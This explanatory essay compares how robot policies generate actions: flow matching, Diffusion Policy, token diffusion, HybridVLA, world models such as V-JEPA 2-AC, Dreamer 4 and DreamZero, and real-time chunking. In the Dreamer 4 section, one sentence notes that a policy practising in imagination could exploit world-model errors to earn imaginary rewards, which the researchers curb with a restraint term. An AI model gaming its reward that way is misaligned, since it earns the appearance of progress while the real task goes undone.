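Driess and colleagues train the main network with tokens but use flow matching to generate the arm's movements. Diffusion suits this job because it outputs continuous movements directly, without rounding them into tokens. It also works on every action in a chunk at once, which helps the actions fit together and usually takes fewer runs of the network than generating dozens of tokens. But the argument against next-token prediction also requires that a partly denoised movement already be worth acting on, which depends on how denoising works.

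### Flow matching on an action chunk

Flow matching starts with a chunk of random numbers and adjusts all of them together over a few steps until they describe a plausible movement.

To train the network, engineers take a recorded chunk a and a list of noise z of the same length, in which each number comes from a standard normal distribution. They pick a value of t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

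a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·z

Here t measures progress in denoising, not time on the robot's clock. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded movement. As t increases, the mixture travels in a straight line from one to the other, with the constant velocity

a − z

The network receives the mixture, t, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to output this velocity. Training minimises the squared difference between its output and a − z. *ACG* (2025), a paper on making robot actions more coherent, uses the same mixture.

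At run time there is no recorded chunk to aim for. The policy draws fresh noise and follows the velocity v that the network predicts, in steps of size δ:

a_{t+δ} = a_t + δ·v

The policies in *π0* (2024) and *ACG* both generate a chunk of actions with Euler's method, which follows a curve in steps, using the known direction at each point. The π0 policy takes ten steps of 0.1, while the ACG policy takes sixteen. In π0, every action in the chunk can influence every other at each step, so the end of a movement can affect its beginning.

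Each step runs the action module again, which adds latency. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the actions the robot has just carried out instead of from noise, and learning to turn them into the next chunk.

### Diffusion Policy and its successors

In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) used an older form of diffusion. Their network predicts the noise in a noisy chunk of actions. The sampler subtracts some of that noise, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. They trained the network with 100 noise levels but ran only ten iterations on real robots, which took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. The policy processes the camera images once per chunk, not once per iteration.

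The Diffusion Policy paper reports an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier methods across 15 tasks from four benchmarks. The gains seem to be relative, since the paper counts an increase from 71% to 94% on a block-pushing task as 32%. In one test on a real robot, the arm had to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move out of the way. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 20% and 0% for the two earlier methods.

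One of Chi and colleagues' explanations is that denoising can represent more than one good movement. When the arm could go around the T-shaped block on either side, their policy sent it each way about equally often, without switching partway. Two of the earlier methods favoured one side, and a third switched back and forth between the two sides.

Another explanation is that the policy predicts whole sequences of actions. Some earlier methods chose each action separately, so consecutive actions could belong to different routes. They could also get stuck when the demonstrations contained pauses, because such policies easily learn to stay still.

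A third explanation concerns training. One of the earlier methods gives each action a an "energy" E, which is low for good actions, and defines

p(a | o) = e^(−E(o, a)) / Z(o)

where o is the observation and Z(o) makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(o) is very hard to compute, and poor approximations make training unstable. Diffusion learns the gradient of log p(a | o) with respect to the action. Because Z(o) does not depend on the action, it drops out of the gradient.

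Only some of this supports diffusion in particular. A FAST-based policy also predicts a whole chunk, and an autoregressive model can stick to one option by conditioning each action on the previous ones. Later experiments suggest that having several distinct options rarely explains diffusion's success. None of the methods Chi and colleagues beat was a pretrained VLA, and Diffusion Policy did not consistently outperform the autoregressive policy that Hu and colleagues tested later.

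Chi and colleagues also point out that any policy that predicts chunks of actions has to model, in a limited sense, how its own actions change the world. Suppose a demonstrator always moves the hand half of the remaining distance to a cup. From 8 centimetres away, the next three movements are 4, 2 and 1 centimetres. To predict all three from the first image, a network has to learn how each movement changes the remaining distance.

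π0 brought flow matching to VLAs, and its successor π0.6 enlarged the action module from 300 million to 860 million parameters. According to *π∗0.6* (2025), its training follows the method of Driess and colleagues, which combines FAST tokens with flow matching. GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, also generates its actions with a diffusion module attached to a vision-language network.

### What an early estimate contains

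Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle and its action is a single number, −1 for passing on the left and +1 for the right. With any value between −0.5 and 0.5, the robot hits the obstacle. In the demonstrations, experts went left and right equally often.

During denoising, the policy has some current value a_t = x. Different pairs of action and noise can produce the same x, such as a leftward action with one noise value and a rightward action with another. The squared error is lowest if the network predicts the average of the velocity a − z over all the possible pairs. Since a − z equals (a − x)/(1 − t), this is equivalent to predicting the average final action.

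The average is easy to calculate here. If the action is +1, the mixture has a normal distribution with mean t and standard deviation 1 − t. If the action is −1, the mean is −t. Bayes' rule then gives

P(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2tx/(1−t)²))

The best estimate of the final action is the probability of right minus the probability of left, which simplifies to

best estimate = tanh(t·x / (1 − t)²)

At t = 0.2 and x = 0.5, the fraction is 0.1/0.64, or about 0.16, so the estimate is about 0.15 and the probability of going right is 58%. At t = 0.5 and the same x, the fraction is 1, so the estimate is about 0.76 and the probability of going right is 88%. A robot that acted on the first estimate would hit the obstacle, while one that acted on the second would get past it.

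The table follows a complete run of five Euler steps from a noise value of 0.6, assuming a perfectly trained network.

| t | Current value | Best estimate of the final action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The robot ends up passing safely on the right. If it had to move at t = 0.2 or t = 0.4, it would hit the obstacle whether it used the current value or the best estimate. At t = 0.6, only the best estimate is safe.

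The sign of the starting noise determines which side the policy takes. Any positive starting value ends at +1 and any negative one at −1, because the velocities are symmetrical and a run never crosses zero. But the early estimates don't show this. If the policy took one big step from noise, it would output exactly 0 every time and drive into the middle of the obstacle.

The robot's early estimate is therefore "coarse" in a different sense from the walker's. Jumping makes sense whether the walker has seen a snake or a stick, but the robot's estimate averages left and right, which makes it a bad version of either.

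The danger of acting on an early estimate depends on how much the options differ. If every expert had passed on the right, at positions scattered closely around +1, the best estimate would be about +1 from the start, and further denoising would only make it more precise. Even with two routes, the first actions may be safe. If both routes begin straight ahead, the average of their first actions is also straight ahead, and the robot can start moving before the rest is decided. Some planners use this by keeping later actions noisier than earlier ones.

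### Diffusion over tokens

Diffusion can also work with tokens. Adding a little random noise has no obvious meaning for an item from a fixed list, so many token-based diffusion models hide items instead. In masked generation, every position starts as a blank. The network predicts probabilities for all the blanks at once, and the sampler fills in the positions with the highest-probability predictions. It then repeats this for the remaining blanks, so a sequence of forty tokens may need only a handful of runs of the network.

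*Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of diffusion over tokens, argues that these models can correct early mistakes, whereas an autoregressive model commits to each token as it goes. The simplest kind of masked generation changes the order in which tokens appear, but it can't revise them either, because each token stays fixed once the sampler has filled it in. Correcting mistakes requires a sampler that can blank out tokens again, or a model that uses a different kind of noise, such as swapping tokens for random ones.

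Filling in several tokens at once also has a drawback, which Sander Dieleman (2026) discusses in *Continuous diffusion language models*. The sampler chooses these tokens independently of each other, given the tokens already in place. A movement can therefore start on one side and continue on the other, as with the model that predicted two actions independently. Using fewer runs makes the model faster but worsens this problem, because each run has to fill in more tokens.

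Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on diffusion language models, describes a growing but unsettled field. Most language models are still autoregressive, but diffusion over tokens has become more prominent with the release of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion. The alternative is to represent tokens as lists of numbers and add continuous noise to those numbers. Research on this approach almost stopped after 2023, when one such model turned out to be 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one, but it revived in 2026.

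Dieleman attributes the revival mainly to flow maps, networks trained to jump from noise to the end of the denoising path in one or a few steps. In the obstacle example, an ideal flow map would send any positive noise value straight to +1 instead of stopping at 0. In theory, a flow map can also keep tokens consistent with each other in a single step, but this is difficult in practice. Dieleman thinks diffusion and autoregression may well coexist. He also warns that many papers evaluate diffusion language models badly, in ways that let a model appear better just by producing less varied text.

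### Robot policies that denoise tokens

Most VLAs start from an autoregressive network, even those that produce actions by diffusion. In *Dream-VL & Dream-VLA*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2025) started instead from Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, and trained it on images and text to make Dream-VL. They then trained Dream-VL and the autoregressive Qwen2.5-VL on simulated robot tasks from LIBERO, without any other robot data. On LIBERO's longest tasks, Dream-VL succeeded 59% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 34%, although Qwen2.5-VL was generally better at ordinary questions about images.

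Accumulating errors may explain the gap. Qwen2.5-VL did best on the long tasks with chunks of five actions, and Dream-VL with chunks of ten. But both networks used simple binning, which Pertsch and colleagues found to be a poor format for autoregressive models. A fairer test would have used FAST tokens for Qwen2.5-VL. The two networks had also been trained differently before they were trained on robot data.

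Dream-VL needed only one denoising step to produce good actions, and generated twelve actions 27 times as fast as the autoregressive network. With one step, the network chooses every token independently. Since this worked on LIBERO, each image there probably leaves only a narrow range of good movements. The result may not hold for a task with two equally good routes.

Further training on 970,000 robot recordings turned Dream-VL into Dream-VLA, which scored 97.2% on LIBERO against 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. That lead is too small to show which design is better. For this version, Ye and colleagues used four-step flow matching instead of denoising action tokens, to make the movements more precise.

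On four simulated tasks for a small WidowX arm, the model had a completion rate of 60.4%, compared with 18.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. Ye and colleagues report a score of 71.4%, but that figure combines completed tasks with successful grasps. On simulated tasks for a different robot, the model scored 60.5%, the same as π0-FAST.

*Unified Diffusion VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies masked generation to images and actions together. The model fills in tokens for a future camera image and FAST tokens for the action during the same series of steps. The action tokens can draw on the image tokens, but not the other way around. This lets the predicted image guide the action before either is complete.

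The advertised fourfold increase in inference speed over autoregressive methods comes from comparing ways of generating tokens for the same model. Denoising images and actions jointly produced 219.3 tokens per second, while generating tokens one at a time produced 50.2. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row, joint denoising completed 4.64 tasks on average, compared with 4.35 for denoising images and actions separately and 4.18 for autoregressive generation.

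The speed-up is real, but it is over a very slow method, generating future images one token at a time. A policy that outputs only actions avoids generating images altogether. Tokens per second also doesn't measure how soon a robot arm can move. Chen and colleagues call their 92.7% on LIBERO state of the art, but their comparison leaves out OpenVLA-OFT, which scored higher without diffusion or predicted images.

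### Using both methods in one network

In *HybridVLA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to the usual way of adding diffusion to a VLA. In models such as π0 and GR00T N1, the part that generates movements has not learned from internet data and only receives features from the network that has. HybridVLA uses a single 7-billion-parameter language model to produce the features and generate the movements. The model first denoises a continuous action in four steps, then generates a second version as binned tokens, conditioned on the first. Training minimizes the sum of the diffusion and token-prediction losses.

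If the network's average confidence in the action tokens is above 96%, the robot carries out the average of the two actions. Otherwise it uses the denoised action alone. This threshold offers some protection against the risk of averaging shown in the obstacle example. If six of the seven tokens were certain and the seventh were split evenly between left and right, average confidence would be about 93%, and the robot would ignore the tokens.

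Liu and colleagues tested HybridVLA on ten simulated tasks from a benchmark called RLBench, and on real robots with one or two arms.

| Test | HybridVLA | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated tasks | 78% | π0 61%, CogACT 60%, OpenVLA-OFT 45%, OpenVLA 41% |
| Five real tasks, one arm | 83% | CogACT 61%, π0 45% |
| Five real tasks, two arms | 71% | π0 55% |

The reported gains of 17% in simulation and 19% on real robots are percentage-point differences from the best competing policy, and the real-robot figure is an average over the two kinds of robot. The competing policies may have been at a disadvantage in simulation because the models apparently ran without action chunks, which π0 and OpenVLA-OFT normally rely on.

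Comparisons within HybridVLA are more informative about diffusion because the network and the robot data stay the same. When Liu and colleagues trained the network with only one method, diffusion succeeded in 65% of simulated trials and autoregression in 57%. After training with both, the network succeeded in 72% of trials using only its denoised actions and 65% using only its tokens. Each method improved when the network also learned the other, and diffusion kept a lead of seven or eight points. Part of that lead may come from binning the actions into tokens rather than from the order of generation.

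Which method did better also depended on the task. Denoised actions were better for putting a wine bottle in a rack, with 85% against 45%, but tokens were better for sweeping dirt into a dustpan, with 85% against 55%. Combining them raised the average to 78% but slowed the policy to 6.1 runs per second, compared with 9.4 with denoised actions alone on the same graphics card.

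## The case for world models, and how they differ from diffusion

Diffusion is a way to produce an output, and a world model is defined by what it predicts, so a world model may or may not use diffusion. A policy draws an action a from the distribution p(a | o), where o is the current camera image. A world model predicts o′, the image a moment later, from p(o′ | o, a). Diffusion can sample from either distribution. Diffusion Policy uses it for actions, and Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, uses it for future frames. A network that computes the next state in a single pass is a world model that doesn't use diffusion.

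A robot also needs a way to turn a world model's predictions into movements. It can search through possible actions before each move, use a policy already trained inside the model, or generate the future and the matching actions together. These methods differ greatly in how long the robot must wait before moving.

### Searching for an action

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that does not use diffusion. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", a design that Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, proposed in 2022. An encoder network turns each image into features, lists of numbers that summarise what the image shows. The model then predicts features instead of pixels.

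Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers use more than a million hours of internet video. They hide parts of each video, and a predictor has to work out the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The predictions would be perfect but useless if the encoder gave every video the same features. To prevent this collapse, the researchers compute the target features with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training signal cannot change directly.

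The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The new predictor receives the features of the current frame, the gripper's position and an action, and predicts the features of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". To predict further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input, which makes it autoregressive over time.

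To control a robot, V-JEPA 2-AC needs a picture of the goal. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. Encode the current image and the goal picture as features z and z_g.
2. Draw several hundred random candidate plans, each consisting of one or more actions.
3. Predict the features that each plan would lead to, and score the plan by their distance from the goal's features.
4. Draw new candidates that resemble the best ones, and repeat this for several rounds.
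5. Carry out the first action of the final plan, take a new image and start again.

The score for a plan a is

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P is the predictor, s is the arm's current state, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Lower is better. The scores don't have to be exact, because the robot looks again after each action. In one reaching test the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the lowest score was at about 5. A robot that acts on such a score stops halfway and can cover the rest in later steps.

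Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. In one, they also ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, after training it further on the same robot dataset.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both laboratories | V-JEPA 2-AC, second laboratory | Cosmos, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
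| Grasp a cup | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 50% | 0% |

Octo, an earlier VLA, succeeded in at most 15% of the grasping and pick-and-place trials. There were few trials, though, and the researchers supplied three goal pictures for each pick-and-place task, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. A person had therefore already divided the task into stages, which may be why V-JEPA 2-AC placed cups more reliably than it grasped them.

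V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took four minutes on the same graphics card. V-JEPA 2-AC also scored ten times as many candidate actions, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate, taking about 2 milliseconds for each compared with about 300 for Cosmos. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes the advantage as roughly fifteenfold, which understates it because that figure compares only total time. Both models planned only one action ahead in this comparison.

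Sixteen seconds is still far too long for handling a moving object. The arm stands still during the search, and a cup travelling at half a metre per second would move eight metres in that time. Planning further ahead is even harder, because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The model also has to infer from the image which way the robot's axes point, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

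*RoboJEPA* (October 2026) keeps the frozen encoder and the search but replaces the 62 hours of video with a large collection of demonstrations from several kinds of robot. This addresses the shortage of robot data, but the system still has to search before every action.

### Practising inside the model

A robot can avoid this search if its policy learned during training which actions to choose. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that practises inside a world model. They tested it mainly in the video game Minecraft, where it sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard.

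This world model does use diffusion. It generates video one frame at a time, in a compressed form, using flow matching. A standard version needed 64 denoising steps per frame and generated only 0.8 frames per second. Cutting the steps to four made it much faster but raised a standard measure of video error from 306 to 875.

The researchers recovered most of the loss by giving the network the step size as an input and training it so that each large step ended where two half-sized steps would. The error fell to 329 with no loss of speed. Further changes reduced it to 57 at 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

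Training the agent takes three phases. The world model first learns to predict frames from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The researchers then add outputs that copy the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular tool. In the last phase, the policy practises starting from recorded situations. It picks an action, the world model generates the next frame, the reward output scores it, and the cycle repeats.

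The policy improves by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward. For each imagined moment, the method computes

A = R − v

where R estimates the total future reward in that imagined run and v is the total that the network had expected. The policy becomes more likely to take actions with a positive A and less likely to take those with a negative one. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by 0.997, so a reward 1,000 actions away, or 50 seconds in the game, counts for about 5% of its value. A further term keeps the policy close to what the human players did. Without some such restraint, a policy could learn to exploit mistakes in the world model that earn imaginary rewards.

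In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. A VLA that Hafner and colleagues trained on the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11% of games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained on Minecraft with an earlier Dreamer discovered diamonds, but those agents practised for up to 100 million steps in the game itself. Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings and its own predictions. Learning without real practice matters for robots, because a half-trained policy can break things when it practises on a real arm.

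Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model directly by having a person try to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's world model takes only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

One general argument for world models is that they can learn from video without recorded actions, and another experiment supports this. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 of them. The model achieved 85% or 100% of the improvement that came from supplying all the actions, depending on the measure. Internet video could therefore teach a model a great deal about physics even though it contains no motor commands.

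The evidence from robotics is more limited. The researchers trained the world model on robot videos, and people could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects or flip a bowl. The researchers did not report training a policy in the world model and running it on a real robot.

### Generating frames and actions together

World action models do control real robots, and they neither search nor practise in imagination. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe how their model, DreamZero, divides the problem. Leaving out the arm's own state, the division is

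p(o′, a | o, c) = p(o′ | o, c) · p(a | o, o′)

where o now stands for the images so far, c for the instruction, o′ for the coming frames and a for the actions that go with them. The first factor predicts what the cameras will show as the robot carries out the instruction. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which works out the actions that would turn the present scene into the predicted one.

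The first factor depends on an instruction, while the world model formula at the start of this section depends on a proposed action. A world model such as V-JEPA 2-AC can therefore compare what would happen if the arm moved left with what would happen if it moved right. A world action model predicts how the task will go, based on how it went in the training data. It can't compare alternatives, but it needs to generate only one future.

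DreamZero starts with noise for both the frames and the actions, and a single network denoises them together, so each can influence the other. LingBot-VA generates them in separate steps, with a large part of its network for the video and a smaller part for the actions. Both models start from a video generator called Wan, and both replace the predicted frames in their memory with real ones. The table gives the timing that Ye, Ge and colleagues report for the fastest version of DreamZero and that Li, Zhang and colleagues report for LingBot-VA.

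| | DreamZero | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 14 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Denoising steps | 1 for frames and actions together | 5 for frames, then 10 for actions |
| Actions per chunk | 48 | 16 |
| Time to compute a chunk | 0.15 seconds | About 0.5 seconds |
| New chunks per second | About 7 | About 2 |
| Actions per second | 30 | About 32 |
| Hardware | NVIDIA GB200 data-centre processors | One RTX 5880 Ada workstation card |

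The two models send commands to the motors at almost the same rate, but DreamZero can take in new images more than three times as often. The rate of new images matters more when someone is pulling a cup away. If DreamZero switches to each new chunk of predicted actions as soon as it is ready, it carries out only four or five of the 48 actions in each chunk.

DreamZero originally took 5.7 seconds per chunk. Ye, Ge and colleagues first let the arm keep moving during the computation. They then split the work between processors, used less precise arithmetic, and skipped denoising steps that would have changed the estimate in nearly the same direction as the previous one. These changes cut the time to about 0.35 seconds. A final round of training taught the network to produce clean actions while the frames were still noisy, which cut the denoising steps from four to one. The robot can therefore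 act before its predicted video is fully denoised, though this doesn't settle how much of the future it needs to generate.

Researchers in both projects found advantages in generating video in chronological order. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed LingBot-VA's rule that each prediction may depend only on the past, average success in simulation fell from 93% to 81%. Ye, Ge and colleagues report smoother movements from the autoregressive design. Diffusion within a chunk and autoregression between chunks seem to work well together.

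The strongest argument for world action models, which Dreamer 4 also supports, is that predicting frames requires no recorded actions, so a robot can learn from videos of people and other robots. When Ye, Ge and colleagues gave DreamZero either 12 minutes of video of humans or 20 minutes of video of a different robot, its performance on unfamiliar tasks improved by more than 42% in relative terms.

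However, the robot's movements are only as good as the video the model predicts. Most of DreamZero's failures began when it predicted the wrong frames and the robot accurately carried out the movements they showed. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that LingBot-VA may do worse when something unusual happens, such as a person undoing part of its work.

*Action Images* (2026) relies on video even more heavily. It draws the actions themselves as images, so the video generator needs no separate module for movement. The paper leaves faster generation and closed-loop control to future work, so it does not yet show that this approach can cope with a changing scene.

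### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after twelve years as its chief AI scientist and founded a company, AMI, to develop world models. In a talk reported by Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. He accepts that language models are useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but he doesn't believe they will lead to real intelligence. Separately, he argues that errors compound when a model generates one token after another.

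His alternative is a machine that learns mostly by observation, predicts the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC is a small working example. This programme differs from most work on video generation because its predictions are abstract. Assran and colleagues point out that a model can predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A model that has to produce every pixel uses part of its capacity on the grass, which an encoder can leave out.

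For the same reason, LeCun does not equate generating video with having a world model. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) reserves the term for a representation that faithfully maps the underlying variables of the world, such as positions and velocities. A convincing video is not enough to meet that standard, because a model may produce one without any usable record of where things are. Some video generators could still qualify, and Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, describe Cosmos as a world model.

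Ye, Ge and colleagues reply that video generators have already learned how things move from internet video, whereas models that predict in an abstract space learn this from scratch. They cite V-JEPA 2 as an example, which is only partly right, because its action predictor started from scratch but its encoder had already learned from a million hours of video. They also argue that robots will improve as video generators do, and their finding that most of DreamZero's failures started in the generated video supports this.

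LeCun's objection about wasted capacity applies less directly to Dreamer 4, DreamZero and LingBot-VA, because they predict compressed frames instead of raw pixels. It still applies because a decoder must be able to rebuild the picture from those compressed frames, so they have to retain much of the visual detail, such as the grass.

The related objection about speed depends on how a robot uses the video. Cosmos took four minutes per action because it had to generate hundreds of futures each time. DreamZero generates one future and produces 48 actions in 0.15 seconds, though on much more powerful hardware. Video generation is a poor way to search through actions one by one, but it could still work for a policy.

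### When a representation recovers the true state

An encoder that can discard the grass might also discard something the robot needs. Klindt and colleagues therefore ask when a representation is certain to preserve the true state of the world.

Suppose the true state is a list of N numbers z, such as the joint angles of an arm. The camera turns z into an image in some complicated way, and the encoder turns the image into a representation h(z). The ideal result is

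h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The representation then has the same shape as the true state, with all distances intact, and differs only in its orientation.

The theorem concerns LeJEPA, a version of JEPA that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. It trains the encoder on pairs of nearby moments with true states z and z′. Training minimises

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

and requires the representation to follow a standard normal distribution, which prevents collapse. Klindt and colleagues assume that the true state also follows a standard normal distribution and changes according to

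z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the two moments are, and η is fresh random noise. They prove that the training loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz. A perfectly trained encoder therefore has to recover the true state.

An example with one variable and ρ = 0.9 shows why. If the representation is z itself, its values at the two moments have a correlation of 0.9, and the loss is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. A nonlinear representation such as (z² − 1)/√2 has the same mean and variance, but its correlation is only 0.9², or 0.81, so the loss rises to 0.38. The correlation drops to 0.9³ for cubic terms and is lower still for higher powers. Nonlinearity always makes the representation harder to predict, so training pushes the encoder towards a linear one.

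Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. They consider worlds in which the variables are independent, their overall distribution stays the same, and each change includes added noise. Among these worlds, only those with normally distributed variables guarantee recovery. If training only gets close to the minimum, the error in the recovered state stays within a limit that shrinks as training gets closer.

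A further theorem proves that planning in the recovered space gives the same plan as planning with the true state, provided that rotating the space does not change the cost. Straight-line distance to a goal meets this condition. V-JEPA 2-AC uses a different distance, under which the point (1, 0) is 1 from the origin before a 45-degree rotation and 1.41 after it. V-JEPA 2-AC also prevents collapse by a different method, so the guarantee does not cover it. The theorems also do not show that a model will correctly learn how actions change the state.

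The researchers tested what happens when the assumptions fail by training encoders on images of a simulated two-joint arm. They measured recovery with R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit and 0 for a fit no better than guessing the average. R² reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, but total R² never rose above 0.5 when they used recordings of 10,000 runs in which the arm pursued a goal.

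That figure measures how well the true angles predict the representation. Predicting the angles from the representation worked better, with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two joints when the paired images were eight frames apart. With consecutive frames, R² was 0.71 for one joint and about zero for the other. Goal-directed data therefore badly distorted the representation but did not always remove the arm's position from it.

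Klindt and colleagues point out that the recordings violated several assumptions: the angles weren't normally distributed, the joints moved at different speeds, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. So the experiment can't show that pursuing a goal was itself the cause. The result still raises a concern for robotics, because most robot recordings show someone trying to complete a task. The researchers recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk, whereas RoboJEPA uses a large collection of demonstrations.

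They also suggest that information about actions could help where the assumptions fail. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such a method by training a JEPA so that each action could be inferred from the representations before and after it. They also tied the representations to the robot's physical position and motion. The model succeeded in 98% of trials on a block-pushing task and 87% on a cube task. Adding position and motion improved planning on all four benchmark tasks compared with using actions alone.

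*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) reports that another model that uses actions, A-JEPA, predicts well even for kinds of robot that were not in its training data. On a new arm, its predictions had an R² of 0.97 one step ahead and 0.94 six steps ahead. LeWorldModel, a JEPA based on the same recipe as LeJEPA, scored 0.62 and 0.49. But the test compares each model's predictions with that model's own features, so an encoder can raise the score by leaving out information that is hard to predict.

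Good predictions may not lead to good plans. Tech Times describes a May 2026 benchmark by Lucas Maes, LeCun and others, called stable-worldmodel, which tests whether planning still works when a scene's appearance changes. One model succeeded in about 51% of trials at pushing a block in simulation. Changing the pusher's colour reduced this to 12%, and changing the background colour reduced it to 6%. After such changes, the size of a model's prediction errors was a poor guide to whether its plans would succeed.

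## The case that the feedback loop matters more than the generator

A predicted future goes out of date, as a camera image does, because no model can predict everything that will change while it computes. Suppose the person pulling the cup keeps changing direction at random, so that after 0.1 seconds the cup is typically 1 centimetre from its position in the best possible forecast. If the changes are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of the elapsed time, reaching 2 centimetres after 0.4 seconds. A token model, a diffusion model and a world model that start from the same image are all subject to this error, and only a newer image can reduce it.

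The main argument that the feedback loop matters more than the generator is that any generator fails if the world changes enough while it computes, and most fail less if new observations keep entering. People who hold this view can still accept that some generators are better than others. Researchers can test the view by checking whether changing how the robot runs the same network makes more difference than changing the network.

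### The trade-off in chunk length

The simplest way to use more observations is to carry out fewer actions from each chunk. At 50 actions per second, carrying out five per chunk instead of 25 lets the policy use a new image every tenth of a second instead of every half second, provided the network can keep up. The robot moves smoothly within a chunk but doesn't respond to changes until the next one. Shorter chunks therefore let it respond sooner, but the arm may jerk between them, because the policy draws fresh noise for each chunk and can settle on a different movement.

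*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes an arm that is about to pass above an obstacle when the next chunk of actions would send it below. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm has carried out several more of the old actions, and switching would require a sharp change of speed. The jerk can also put the robot in a situation absent from its training data.

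Temporal ensembling averages the overlapping chunks. This softens the jerk but can steer the arm into the obstacle, because averaging a path to the left with a path to the right can give a path through the middle. Bidirectional decoding, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also describes, samples many chunks and picks the best one, but this takes much more computation. Many earlier systems instead use synchronous execution, pausing between chunks, which slows the robot down.

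### Real-time chunking, step by step

Black and colleagues' own solution, real-time chunking, borrows from inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. It works with any diffusion or flow-matching policy without retraining. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions, the arm has completed five, and computing a new chunk takes as long as carrying out four actions.

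1. The system takes the latest image and starts computing the next chunk while the arm continues with the current one.
2. It estimates how long the computation will take, using the longest of its recent delays to be safe. Here the estimate is four actions.
3. The arm will carry out four more old actions in that time, so the system holds the first four actions of the new chunk fixed at those values.
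4. The next seven actions overlap with the rest of the old chunk. The system pulls them towards the old values, but less and less strongly, so that the new image can still change them.
5. The last five actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the system generates them from scratch.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the arm switches to it at the fifth action.

The strength of the pull on action i, counting from zero, is

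W_i = c_i · (e^(c_i) − 1) / (e − 1), with c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

where H is the chunk length, s is the number of actions carried out since the last computation began, and d is the delay in actions. In the example, the weight is 1 for the four fixed actions, 0.71 for the fifth, 0.19 for the eighth and 0.01 for the eleventh. It is zero for the last five.

The pull acts during denoising. At each step, the network's predicted velocity v implies an estimate of the finished chunk,

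â = a_t + (1 − t)·v

which is the "best estimate" from the obstacle example. The system compares â with the old actions, multiplies each difference by its weight, and adjusts the velocity to shrink the result. If the old chunk goes above the obstacle, this steers the new chunk above it as well, while denoising could still lead to either route. Fixing only the first four actions and leaving the rest free works less well, because the new chunk can still switch routes straight after them.

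### Tests with added delay

Black and colleagues first tested the method on 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. The policies controlled forces, so a robot couldn't simply hold its position while it waited. The researchers also added random noise to the actions, which made correcting errors along the way important. Real-time chunking coped best with delays of up to four actions, and its lead over bidirectional decoding grew as the delay increased. Temporal ensembling did badly even with no delay.

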